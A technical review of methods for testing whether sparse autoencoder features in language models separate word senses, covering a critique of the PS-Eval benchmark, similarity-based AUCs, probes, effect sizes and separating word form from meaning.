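The highest-scoring tokens are those the feature would promote if no later layers acted on it. A feature at layer 4 still has eight layers to pass through, and these can change its effect completely. A meaningless list of tokens is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is meaningless, although a sensible list is good evidence about the feature.

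The PS-Eval paper gives word lists for three pairs of contexts that use the same word in different senses. "Space" is the most persuasive example, with one list about flight and the other mostly about room and occupancy. The separation isn't perfect, since "shuttle" appears in both lists, with scores of 0.94 and 0.80.

The results for "ball" are only partly convincing. The feature for the pool sentence suggests sport, but the feature for the dance sentence promotes word endings such as "oons" and "istics".

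The "save" example is the least convincing. Minegishi and colleagues interpret one feature as saving money or other resources and the other as saving data, and say that the two sentences clearly show this contrast. But the sentences are about saving someone time and keeping family photographs in a drawer, so neither involves computers. The supposed data feature promotes "Cache", but also "eLL", "TOR", "Marcos" and "Sanctuary", and both features promote "Save". Few readers would guess either sense from these tokens without knowing the intended answer.

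As a first step towards automating this judgement, they gave GPT-4 the two lists for "space" and asked whether the word had the same meaning in both contexts. It answered "different" and gave reasonable definitions. This was the easiest of the three examples, and GPT-4 knew that the lists came from one word in two contexts. A proper test would use all 1,112 pairs and hide the sentences and labels from the judge. The same-meaning pairs matter most, because the paper prints no examples of them. If a judge also answers "different" for same-meaning pairs whose top features differ, the features are splitting uses that a dictionary groups together.

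### SAEs that other groups released

Minegishi and colleagues also ran PS-Eval on three publicly available SAEs, each for a different language model:

| Model | Layer | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 70M | 4 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

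The result for Bloom's GPT-2 SAE is probably the most useful in the paper, because nobody tuned this SAE for the test, its accuracy is consistent with its recall and specificity, and people still use SAEs from the same release. For example, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses one with 24,576 features from the middle of GPT-2. On PS-Eval, Bloom's SAE is clearly better than chance, and nearly all of its errors are failures to separate two senses. It gives matching top features in 94% of same-meaning pairs, but also in 62% of different-meaning pairs.

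For Pythia and Gemma, the 95% interval for J runs from about −0.01 to 0.09, so neither result differs clearly from chance. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that SAEs need separate tuning for each model, and that features from larger and newer models aren't necessarily easier to interpret. Their comparison can't support either point, because too many other things vary with the model.

One of these differences is tokenization, since the single-token filter was designed for GPT-2. Another is the part of the model each SAE was trained on. The Pythia SAE's repository name includes "att", which suggests attention outputs, while the Gemma one's includes "res", which suggests the residual stream. The layers are also at different depths. Gemma 2 2B is far more capable than GPT-2 small, so it would be surprising if its activations didn't distinguish two senses of "space". A simple classifier trained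 on those activations would show whether they do. If they do, the problem lies in the SAE, the choice of layer or the top-feature rule.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a replication of PS-Eval or used it to score new SAEs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) cite the PS-Eval paper. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) also cites it, but evaluates SAEs on other datasets. Ait Hou and Hwa come closest to a direct response, objecting that Minegishi and colleagues study ambiguous words without measuring how much a shared word form distorts the results of interpretability tools.

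A replication would take little work, because the word pairs, the code and Bloom's SAEs are all public. It could produce the full two-by-two table for each layer of GPT-2 small without any new training, and those tables would be enough to test the claim about depth. Testing the ranking of activation functions would take more work, because it requires training new SAEs on general text at the same L0.

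## Comparing whole activation patterns instead of the top feature

Minegishi and colleagues suggest comparing all the features active on a word instead of only the strongest one. Cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap can do this using only the two sentences in a pair. Effect sizes, trained classifiers and a score based on activation distributions require many sentences for each meaning, but they can show more about where the activations differ.

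### Cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap

Write **f** and **g** for the lists of feature activations on the target word in the two sentences. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{g}) = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, g_i}{\lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the features are active in the same proportions and 0 if the two sentences have no active feature in common. It can't be negative for SAE features because their strengths are never negative. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

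Cosine similarity handles both kinds of error that the top-feature rule can make. In the earlier example of two features that swap strengths of 5.1 and 5.0, the top features differ, but the similarity is 0.9998. When a feature for the word "space" (strength 9) outranks the features for astronomy and gaps (strength 6 each), the top features match, but the similarity is only 81/117, or about 0.69.

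Jaccard overlap ignores strengths. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features active in the two sentences, it is the number they share divided by the number active in either:

$$\text{Jaccard}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two examples score 1 and 1/3. A very weak feature counts as much as the strongest one, which is a problem for ReLU SAEs because they keep every positive value. The experimenter can set a minimum strength or use only the 50 strongest features.

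Raw activations need a rule like this too, because almost none of their values are exactly zero. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues took the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of these neurons in Gemma 2 2B, but only 18% of the features in an SAE with about 16,000 features. Some of this drop could come from the SAE having more features to choose from, since 80 is 3.5% of the model's 2,304 neurons but only 0.5% of the SAE's features.

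### From a graded score to an AUC

A similarity of 0.69 doesn't settle whether a pair counts as "same". The experimenter has to choose a cut-off, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose three same-meaning pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and three different-meaning pairs have 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3:

| Cut-off | Recall | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
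| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every cut-off at once. It plots recall against 1 − specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs wrongly classified as "same", as the cut-off falls from the highest similarity to the lowest. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a random same-meaning pair has a higher similarity than a random different-meaning pair, with ties counted as half:

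$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_S\, n_D} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in D} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

Here *S* and *D* are the sets of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, and $s_i$ is the similarity of pair *i*. In the example, the same-meaning pair has the higher similarity in eight of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.89. PS-Eval's 1,112 pairs give 309,136 comparisons. A score unrelated to meaning has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1.

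AUC depends only on how the pairs rank by similarity, so it can compare cosines between lists of 768 numbers with cosines between lists of 24,576, even if the two sets of cosines have different scales.

If we score a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the top-feature rule also has an AUC, equal to (1 + *J*)/2. For Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 SAE, this is 0.66. A graded score can beat this partly by breaking ties, so it also helps to compare the two at the same recall. With that SAE, the top-feature rule has a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.38. If cosine similarity has a clearly higher specificity at the cut-off where its recall is also 0.94, the other features contain useful information that the top feature misses.

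The formula also compares pairs for different words, which adds noise. If every use of "life" has a similar pattern and the uses of "ball" vary a lot, a different-meaning pair for "life" can rank above a same-meaning pair for "ball", even if the pairs for each word are ranked correctly. Computing an AUC for each word and averaging the results avoids this. It works better on a sense-tagged corpus such as SemCor than on PS-Eval, where most words have only a few pairs.

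### PS-Eval's cosine experiment

Minegishi and colleagues measured cosine distances on the different-meaning pairs, both between GPT-2's raw activations and between the feature lists of an SAE with an expansion ratio of 128. The raw activations were close together, and the feature lists were further apart. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 distinguishes the meanings poorly and that the SAE disentangles them.

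The experiment can't show this because it leaves out the same-meaning pairs. An SAE with a separate feature for every activation would have a distance of 1 on every pair, the best possible result in this experiment, but its AUC would be 0.5. This concern is more serious because the experiment uses the largest of their SAEs, and an SAE with more features can more easily assign different ones to similar contexts.

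Raw activations can also have a high cosine similarity simply because they share a large component, even if they separate the meanings well. Take two activations, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), whose second and third numbers represent the two meanings. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0, 0), from both lowers the similarity to 0 but leaves the straight-line distance between them unchanged.

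Suppose a third activation, (10, 0.9, 0.1), comes from another use of the first meaning. Its cosine distance from (10, 1, 0) is about 0.0001, compared with 0.0099 between the two different meanings. Both distances look negligible on a histogram that runs from 0 to 1, but the distance between different meanings is about 100 times as large. A set of pairs like these would have an AUC of 1.

### A fair comparison with raw activations

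The fair test is to compute cosine similarities for all 1,112 pairs, once from the SAE's features and once from the raw activations, and compare the two AUCs. Both should use the same prompts and token positions, and the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling words, as with J.

The average should also be subtracted from the raw activations before they are compared. The SAE's encoder already subtracts a learned offset, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, which can remove much of what all activations share. Otherwise, the SAE could score higher just because of this subtraction. An SAE with a random encoder would again be a useful control.

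Nobody seems to have published this comparison for word senses, but Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) made a similar one for a different task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, they matched entries between separate databases and formal languages, such as the class "trainstation" in one knowledge graph and "RailwayStation" in another. They ranked the candidates by cosine similarity and usually scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

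Removing the shared part of the raw activations often helped. Yang and colleagues subtracted the average and then removed the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. For Gemma 2 9B, this raised the score from 0.65 to 0.76 on matching Chinese terms to English ones and from 0.86 to 0.93 on one pair of knowledge graphs. It made little difference for code and tables.

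Plain SAE features did worse than raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and were at most 0.012 better in the other three. If the same held for word senses, the larger distances in PS-Eval's experiment would come with a lower AUC.

The result is poor partly because SAE features also have a shared part. Sun and colleagues describe some dense features that lie almost entirely within the first principal components of the activations, so the direction that dominates the raw activations can reappear as a few features that are active nearly everywhere.

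Yang and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying each feature's activation by a weight that is larger for rarer features:

$$\text{idf}_i = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{N}{1 + \text{df}_i}\right)$$

*N* is the number of entries and $\text{df}_i$ is the number of entries on which feature *i* is active. Search engines use similar weights to keep words like "the" from dominating a match. With these weights, SAE features scored higher than raw activations on every task for Gemma 2 9B. In the most extreme case, matching statements between two proof languages, the scores were 0.21 for raw activations, 0.10 for plain SAE features and 0.66 for weighted ones. The learned features also mattered, since random features with the same weights did worse than raw activations on every task.

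Applying the same weights to PS-Eval could backfire. It has 2,224 sentences, counting both sides of every pair. A feature active on 20 of them would get about seven times the weight of a feature active on half. Because the weight applies to both sentences, its effect on the numerator of the cosine would be about 45 times as large. A feature that responds only to the token "space" is rare across the whole dataset, so it would get a high weight despite being active for every sense of the word. It would be better to measure how rare a feature is among sentences that contain the same word, but that again requires more sentences per word than PS-Eval has.

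### Effect sizes for single features

Pair scores show whether two patterns are alike but not which features separate the senses of a word. With several sentences for each of two senses, *A* and *B*, an experimenter can compute Cohen's *d* for every feature:

$$d_i = \frac{|\mu_{A,i} - \mu_{B,i}|}{\sigma_i}$$

The numerator is the difference between the feature's average strengths for the two senses, and $\sigma_i$ is its typical spread within one sense. If a feature averages 6 for the outer space sense and 1 for the gap sense, with a standard deviation of 2 for each, *d* is 2.5. Ait Hou and Hwa call this measure the "sense selectivity index" and use it to sort neurons and features into those that separate two senses and those that don't.

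With few sentences and many features, some features will have a large *d* by chance. If activations are normally distributed and each sense has five sentences, a feature unrelated to meaning has a *d* above 2 about 1.3% of the time, which would be about seven false discoveries per word among 531 active features. SAE features are inactive on most inputs, which makes *d* even less reliable, because a feature that is active in only one of the ten sentences gives a poor estimate of the spread. Choosing features on half of the sentences and computing *d* on the other half guards against both problems.

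### Classifiers trained on the features

A classifier can combine many features, including ones that separate the senses only weakly. The usual choice is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{sense } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{f} + b)}}$$

Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Running the same kind of probe on the raw activations shows whether the SAE has kept the information about meaning. The SAE computes its features from those activations, so it can't add information, but it might make the existing information easier for a simple probe to use.

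In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page. For each task, they selected the *k* features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually with *k* = 16 or 128, and trained logistic regression probes on them. They compared these probes with five methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

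The SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. They didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, the conditions in which Kantamneni and colleagues had expected interpretable features to be most useful. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs, including ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, on the smaller Gemma 2 2B and found no statistically significant improvement from older designs to newer ones.

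One of their failures is particularly relevant to word senses. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on the same sentences in French. The feature tracked the English words more than the idea of a living room.

SAE features did have an advantage on data with many wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On those sentences, one SAE feature agreed with the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression on the raw activations did. A probe learns from the wrong labels, whereas an SAE is trained without labels. WiC's labels include doubtful cases like "torrent", so a probe that scores higher than a single feature may do so partly because it has learned how the dictionary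 divides senses.

**Probes for word senses.** He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, ran a test on CoarseWSD-20, the dataset of 20 ambiguous nouns. They trained their SAE on the rows of the model's output matrix, unlike the SAEs in PS-Eval. Each row belongs to one token and determines how strongly an activation predicts that token. The SAE breaks the row for "bug" into features, some related to insects and others to software faults, and the context determines how much each one contributes to the score for "bug".

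For each sense, they chose the eight features whose contributions in the training sentences differed most from those for the other senses. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight features had the largest total. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each sense so that common senses don't dominate:

| Method | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B | R1-Llama 8B |
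|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
| All features | 94.7% | 97.0% | 89.2% |
| Whole activation | 95.8% | 97.1% | 92.0% |
| Eight features, shuffled training labels | 40.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |

The whole activation gives the best results for all three models, even though He and colleagues used a very simple classifier for it, which picks the sense with the nearest average activation. The full set of features comes close, and eight features per sense are enough to reach about 90% on the two Qwen models. This gives some support to the idea that a few features can identify a sense, but it is only indirect evidence about ordinary SAEs, which learn from activations.

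Ait Hou and Hwa trained probes on GPT-2's MLP neurons, without an SAE, and identified the senses of the same 20 words with 88.3% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may come from predicting the more common sense, because CoarseWSD-20 is very unbalanced for words like "pitcher" and Ait Hou and Hwa report plain accuracy. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-2 distinguishes word senses poorly.

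A probe can identify word senses accurately even if no single feature stands for a sense. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies parts of speech from 498 SAE features, 12% of which serve more than one class. Some classes needed only a few features to cover 95% of their words, while others needed many more. If senses are also represented by groups of features, two uses of a word in the same sense could have different top features from the same group. PS-Eval would count this as an error, but a probe would not. Starting the probe with one feature and adding more would show how many features each sense needs.

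PS-Eval has too few sentences per word to train a separate probe for each word. One can instead train a single probe on pairs, with the differences $|f_i - g_i|$ as inputs and "same" or "different" as the label. The target words in the test pairs should not appear as target words in the training pairs, or the probe could learn which label each word usually has.

### The concept separability score

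Effect sizes compare averages, but two sets of activations can have the same average and very different shapes. The separability score of Fereidouni and colleagues compares the whole distributions. Its calculation has four steps:

1. For each neuron or feature *j*, estimate the distribution of its activations for each of *k* concepts, $p_1, \dots, p_k$.
2. Average these distributions to get a mixture, *M*.
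3. Subtract the average entropy of the separate distributions from the entropy of the mixture. Entropy, *H*, measures how unpredictable a value is, and the result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)$$

4. Divide by the largest possible value, $\log_2 k$, take the square root to get a distance between 0 and 1, and average over all *d* neurons or features in the layer:

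$$S = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \sqrt{\frac{\text{JSD}_j}{\log_2 k}}$$

Suppose there are two concepts and a feature is either strong or weak. If it is always strong for one concept and always weak for the other, the distance is 1. If it is strong 90% of the time for one and 10% for the other, the distance is 0.73. For 60% and 40% it is 0.17, and for identical distributions it is 0.

Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to Gemma 2 2B and its publicly available SAEs:

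| Concepts | Model's own neurons | SAE, 16,000 features (L0 116) | SAE, 65,000 features (L0 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories (14) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher on all five datasets, and the larger SAE always outscores the smaller one. However, none of the concepts is a word sense. A feature could separate nouns from verbs perfectly and still fail to distinguish "space" meaning outer space from "space" meaning a gap, because both are nouns.

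Fereidouni and colleagues also automatically assign a distance of 1 to features that are active for only one concept. A feature that is active on a single noun in the entire dataset therefore gets a perfect score, even though we learn little from it about nouns in general. If 30% of the smaller SAE's features were active for only one part of speech, and the rest separated the classes no better than the model's neurons, the average would be 0.54, the same as the published score.

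The rule also suggests that the distributions leave out inputs where the feature is inactive. If so, a feature active on 90% of nouns and 2% of verbs, at similar strengths for both, would score close to 0 despite being a good noun detector.

In their separate experiments on removing concepts from the model, Fereidouni and colleagues exclude features that are active on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs. Computing the separability score without these rarely active features would show how much they contribute to the SAEs' lead. To apply the score to word senses, an experimenter could treat the senses of one word as the concepts. Estimating the distributions would take far more sentences per sense than SemCor's minimum of five, so CoarseWSD-20 is a better source, at least for its common senses.

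### Choosing a score

| Question | Suitable score | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same feature come first whenever the meaning is the same? | Top-feature match, with J | Labelled pairs |
| Are whole patterns more alike when the meaning is the same? | AUC of cosine similarity | Labelled pairs |
| Are the same features active, whatever their strength? | AUC of Jaccard overlap | Labelled pairs |
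| Which features separate the senses of one word? | Effect size | Several sentences per sense |
| Has the SAE kept the information about meaning? | Probes on features and on raw activations | Many sentences per sense |
| How distinct are feature activations across categories? | Separability score | Many sentences per category |

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two SAEs. Among Gemma 2 2B SAEs with 16,000 features, the one with an L0 of 116 has a separability of 0.539 on parts of speech, compared with 0.425 for one with an L0 of 285. Kantamneni and colleagues found the opposite with probes on Gemma 2 9B, where SAEs with a higher L0 did better. A sparser SAE can have more distinctive features and still lose information that a probe could use, so an experimenter should decide which of these matters before choosing an SAE.

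## Separating word form from word meaning

Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 SAE has the same top feature for both sentences in 62% of PS-Eval's different-meaning pairs, and the test counts all of these as errors. But a feature that is active on "bank" in a sentence about loans and in another about a river may represent the word "bank" rather than mix two concepts. WiC data can't be used to distinguish these cases because both sentences in a pair always contain the target word.

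Testing other words can show whether a feature mixes the two concepts or represents the word "bank". A feature that mixes the concepts should also be active on "lender" and "shore", while a feature for the word should be active on neither.

A feature that responds to a word regardless of its meaning doesn't inflate Youden's J, because it produces matches equally often in same-meaning and different-meaning pairs. But it can hide a separation between senses, because if it is always the strongest feature, J is zero even when weaker features distinguish the senses perfectly.

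### The four-condition design

Ait Hou and Hwa compare pairs of sentences in four conditions:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" and "bank", both about money | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and "dance" |

WiC covers only the top row. For the full design, they used their 407 words from SemCor, with about ten sentences for each of two senses per word. Only 251 of the words had a synonym that appears often enough in SemCor, so the synonym condition has about 12,500 pairs, compared with 40,700 in each of the other conditions. They ran nine models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion), and measured the overlap between MLP neurons at the target word. This part of the study doesn't involve SAEs.

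In every model, average similarity was highest for the same word with the same meaning, followed by the same word with different meanings, then synonyms, then unrelated words. Sharing a word therefore produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. To measure how much more, Ait Hou and Hwa define the lexical contribution ratio. If $s$ is the average similarity in a condition, labelled by what the two uses share, then

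$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{s_{\text{word}} - s_{\text{meaning}}}{s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{neither}}}$$

The name is slightly misleading, because the ratio isn't the share of overlap that comes from word form. Suppose sharing a word adds *w* to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds *m*, and the two effects simply add up. Then

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{w - m}{w + m}$$

A ratio of 0 means word and meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 1 means only the word contributes. The share due to the word is $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$.

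For LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms, with a ratio of 0.45. Word form thus accounts for about 72% of the combined effect. The similarities are tiny, and they differ by only about 0.09 between unrelated words and the same word used in the same sense.

In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, so the share due to word form drops from 87% to 65%. The ratio rises temporarily, from 0.418 to 0.462, between layers 7 and 9 (counting from 0). In ELECTRA, a bidirectional model, it drops to 0.250 at layer 6 and then rises to 0.542 by the final layer. This seems to contradict the paper's statement that the ratio decreases with depth in all models.

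### How far to trust the ratio

The order of the conditions is well supported, but the size of the ratio depends on the data. On CoarseWSD-20, GPT-2's ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.57. Ait Hou and Hwa describe this as a close match to the SemCor results, though the final value is about twice the one on SemCor.

Several features of the design affect the size:

- Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so the synonym condition understates the effect of meaning and raises the ratio.
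- GPT-2 can't use words that come after the target. If the clue to the sense comes later in the sentence, the two senses will look alike for reasons that have nothing to do with how the model represents word form. BERT sees the whole sentence and has a lower minimum (0.209). Against this explanation, Ait Hou and Hwa found no significant correlation between the ratio and the word's position.
- The two senses of each word are very far apart in WordNet, with similarities between 0.10 and 0.22. Closer senses would probably have more overlap. This also weakens one of the paper's robustness checks, which moved the upper limit on similarity between 0.35 and 0.65. Lowering the limit to 0.35 removes none of the chosen pairs.

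Ait Hou and Hwa also try to show that the 251 words with synonyms are typical of all 407 by comparing how far similarity drops when the word stays the same but its meaning changes. They treat this drop as a measure of word form, but it measures the effect of meaning, because the word is the same in both conditions.

They also calculate a version of the ratio that needs no synonyms:

$$R_{\text{no-syn}} = \frac{s_{\text{word}} - s_{\text{neither}}}{s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{neither}}}$$

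This measure covers all 407 words and changes similarly across the layers. It is also easier to interpret because, if the effects are additive, it equals *w*/(*w* + *m*), the share due to word form.

**The embedding baseline.** A word's input vector is the same in every sense, so some overlap between senses is inevitable. To see whether the models add to it, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the same ratio from the input vectors alone and compared it with the ratio at the first layer:

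| Model | Input vectors | First layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | +0.096 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | +0.031 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.882 | 0.910 | +0.028 |
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | +0.022 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | +0.022 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.821 | 0.836 | +0.015 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | −0.041 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | −0.116 |

The paper has no baseline for LLaMA-2-70B. Six of the eight models exceed their baselines, but five of the six do so by about 0.03 or less. In GPT-2 the ratio is already below the baseline at the second layer (0.629) and never returns to it. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the effect isn't merely inherited from the input vectors. But the figures fit at least as well with a simpler account, in which word form enters with the input vector and later layers gradually dilute it.

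The baseline is also an awkward comparison. Input vectors for the same word have a similarity of 1 in any sense, unless the inflection differs, so they contain no information about which sense a sentence uses. The ratio still stays below 1 because synonyms have somewhat similar vectors.

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove word form from the activations. They subtracted each word's synonym average from its own average, found the main directions in these differences, and projected them out. In GPT-2, removing 20 of 3,072 dimensions reduced the ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 and the gap between same-word and synonym similarity from 0.119 to 0.047. But the same table shows same-word similarity rising by 0.019 and synonym similarity falling by 0.054, which would widen the gap to 0.192. The numbers fit if the signs of both changes are reversed. It is worth checking which way the similarities move before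 using this projection to prepare activations for a word-sense test.

### Sense-blind SAE features

Ait Hou and Hwa study individual neurons and features with their sense selectivity index, the absolute value of Cohen's *d* between a word's two senses. They classify a neuron as sense-selective if its index is above 2, and an SAE feature as sense-blind for a word if it is active on both senses and its index is below 0.5.

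They applied this to two sets of GPT-2 SAEs, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000. They counted a feature as active for a word if it was active in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one of the word's senses.

| Layer | Active features per word (32k) | Sense-blind (32k) | Share (32k) | Share (128k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 10.4 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
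| 5 | 21.3 | 4.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

Between 18% and about 32% of active features are therefore sense-blind, and quadrupling the number of features makes little difference. In SAEs with 65,000 features for Pythia 410M, the share is 19% to 36%. PS-Eval's accuracy did improve with SAE size, but mostly at expansion ratios below those of both GPT-2 SAEs here (about 43 and 171).

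The shares seem to be averages over words, which gives extra weight to words with few active features. Dividing one average count by the other gives lower shares, such as 15% instead of 18% at layer 8 and 21% instead of 29% at layer 11.

Ait Hou and Hwa say that these features are monosemantic for a word form. The SAE results don't establish this, because the synonym and unrelated-word conditions were used only in the neuron analysis. A sense-blind feature might identify the word, mix two concepts, or respond to something unrelated to the word or those concepts.

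Feature 5132 in the layer 8 SAE illustrates the problem. It is the dense feature that is sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists this SAE as one of OpenAI's, with 32,768 features. The feature's automatic label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", which is wrong, or at least far too narrow, for a feature that is active on 47.5% of inputs.

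Ait Hou and Hwa think that feature 5132 encodes word form, but it may just respond to content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Sun and colleagues found dense features in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B whose activity they could predict fairly well (AUC about 0.8) from whether a token was a content word. All 407 target words are nouns or verbs, so such a feature would be active on every one of them in every sense. The comparison is imperfect because feature 5132 is in layer 8 of GPT-2, which isn't an early layer. A quick test would be to check whether the feature is also active on words like "the" and "of".

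Feature 5132 also accounts for 232 of the roughly 1,100 sense-blind cases at layer 8, or 21% (407 words with 2.7 sense-blind features per word). The share of sense-blind features would be more informative if it excluded dense features.

### Ten sentences per sense are too few

An effect size from ten sentences per sense is very noisy. Jung and Aloe (2025), in *Standardized Mean Differences*, give its approximate variance as

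$$\text{var}(d) = \frac{n_A + n_B}{n_A n_B} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_A + n_B - 2)}$$

With ten sentences for each sense and a true *d* near zero, the variance is 0.2 and the standard error 0.45. The cut-off of 0.5 is therefore only about one standard error from zero. If activations are normally distributed, the chance that a feature falls below the cut-off is roughly:

| True *d* | Chance of an index below 0.5 |
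|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 13% |

More than a quarter of features with no sensitivity to sense would not get the label, and a quarter of features with a true *d* of 0.8 would wrongly get it. The real error rates could be higher, because SAE feature activations are far from normally distributed.

The cut-off for "sense-blind" is also high. Ait Hou and Hwa describe 0.5 and 2 as the conventional values for small and large effects, but *Meaningful Associations Redux*, a guide to effect sizes, gives Cohen's guidelines as 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. By those guidelines, "sense-blind" would include features with differences just below medium, even without noise.

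These errors both raise and lower the count of sense-blind features, so the published share could be too high or too low. The comparison between the 32k and 128k SAEs is more reliable, since both used the same sentences and the same cut-off.

Under a stricter rule, a feature would count as sense-blind only if the whole 90% confidence interval for *d* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten sentences per sense, no feature could pass, because the interval extends about 0.75 to each side even if the estimate is zero. With about 70 sentences per sense, a feature with no true difference between senses would pass roughly 80% of the time. SemCor has too few sentences for this, but CoarseWSD-20 has enough for the common senses of its 20 nouns.

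### Finding word-form neurons without sense labels

Ait Hou and Hwa partly answer these doubts by also searching, without using the sense labels, for neurons that encode word form. For each word, they looked for neurons with similar activations in all of its sentences and much stronger activations than on other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons, which they call form detectors, were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

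Because the index is noisy, only about 72% of form detectors would fall below the cut-off with ten sentences per sense, even if none were sensitive to sense. The 67.3% found is close to that, which supports their case.

However, the search partly depends on sense. A neuron that averages 6 on one sense and 1 on the other activates inconsistently across the word's sentences, so the consistency requirement tends to exclude it before anyone looks at the labels. The result also concerns neurons rather than SAE features, so it doesn't show that the sense-blind SAE features are form detectors too.

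Another experiment suggests a weaker link between being "sense-blind" and encoding word form. Classifiers trained on sense-blind, sense-selective or random neurons all detected the word with about 85% accuracy. Sense-blind neurons contain less information about meaning than the other two groups, but no more information about the word.

The practical effect of correcting for word form was also modest. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for word form, 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic at layer 6 were no longer flagged. The average across layers was 10.4%. They corrected for only the top 50 form detectors per word and regard these figures as lower bounds.

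### Features for single tokens

Some SAE features clearly respond to particular tokens, but estimates of how many vary widely. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) fed GPT-2 single tokens with no other text and recorded which features activated in Bloom's SAEs. They estimated that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

Their explanation is that some short sequences appear millions of times more often than others in an SAE's training data, and a token's activation stays fairly close to what it would be without context. Features for common tokens are therefore an efficient way to reduce reconstruction error. They also found that features in larger SAEs respond to smaller sets of tokens. This may be why a fourfold increase in size didn't reduce the share of sense-blind features, since the extra features can represent more words as easily as more senses.

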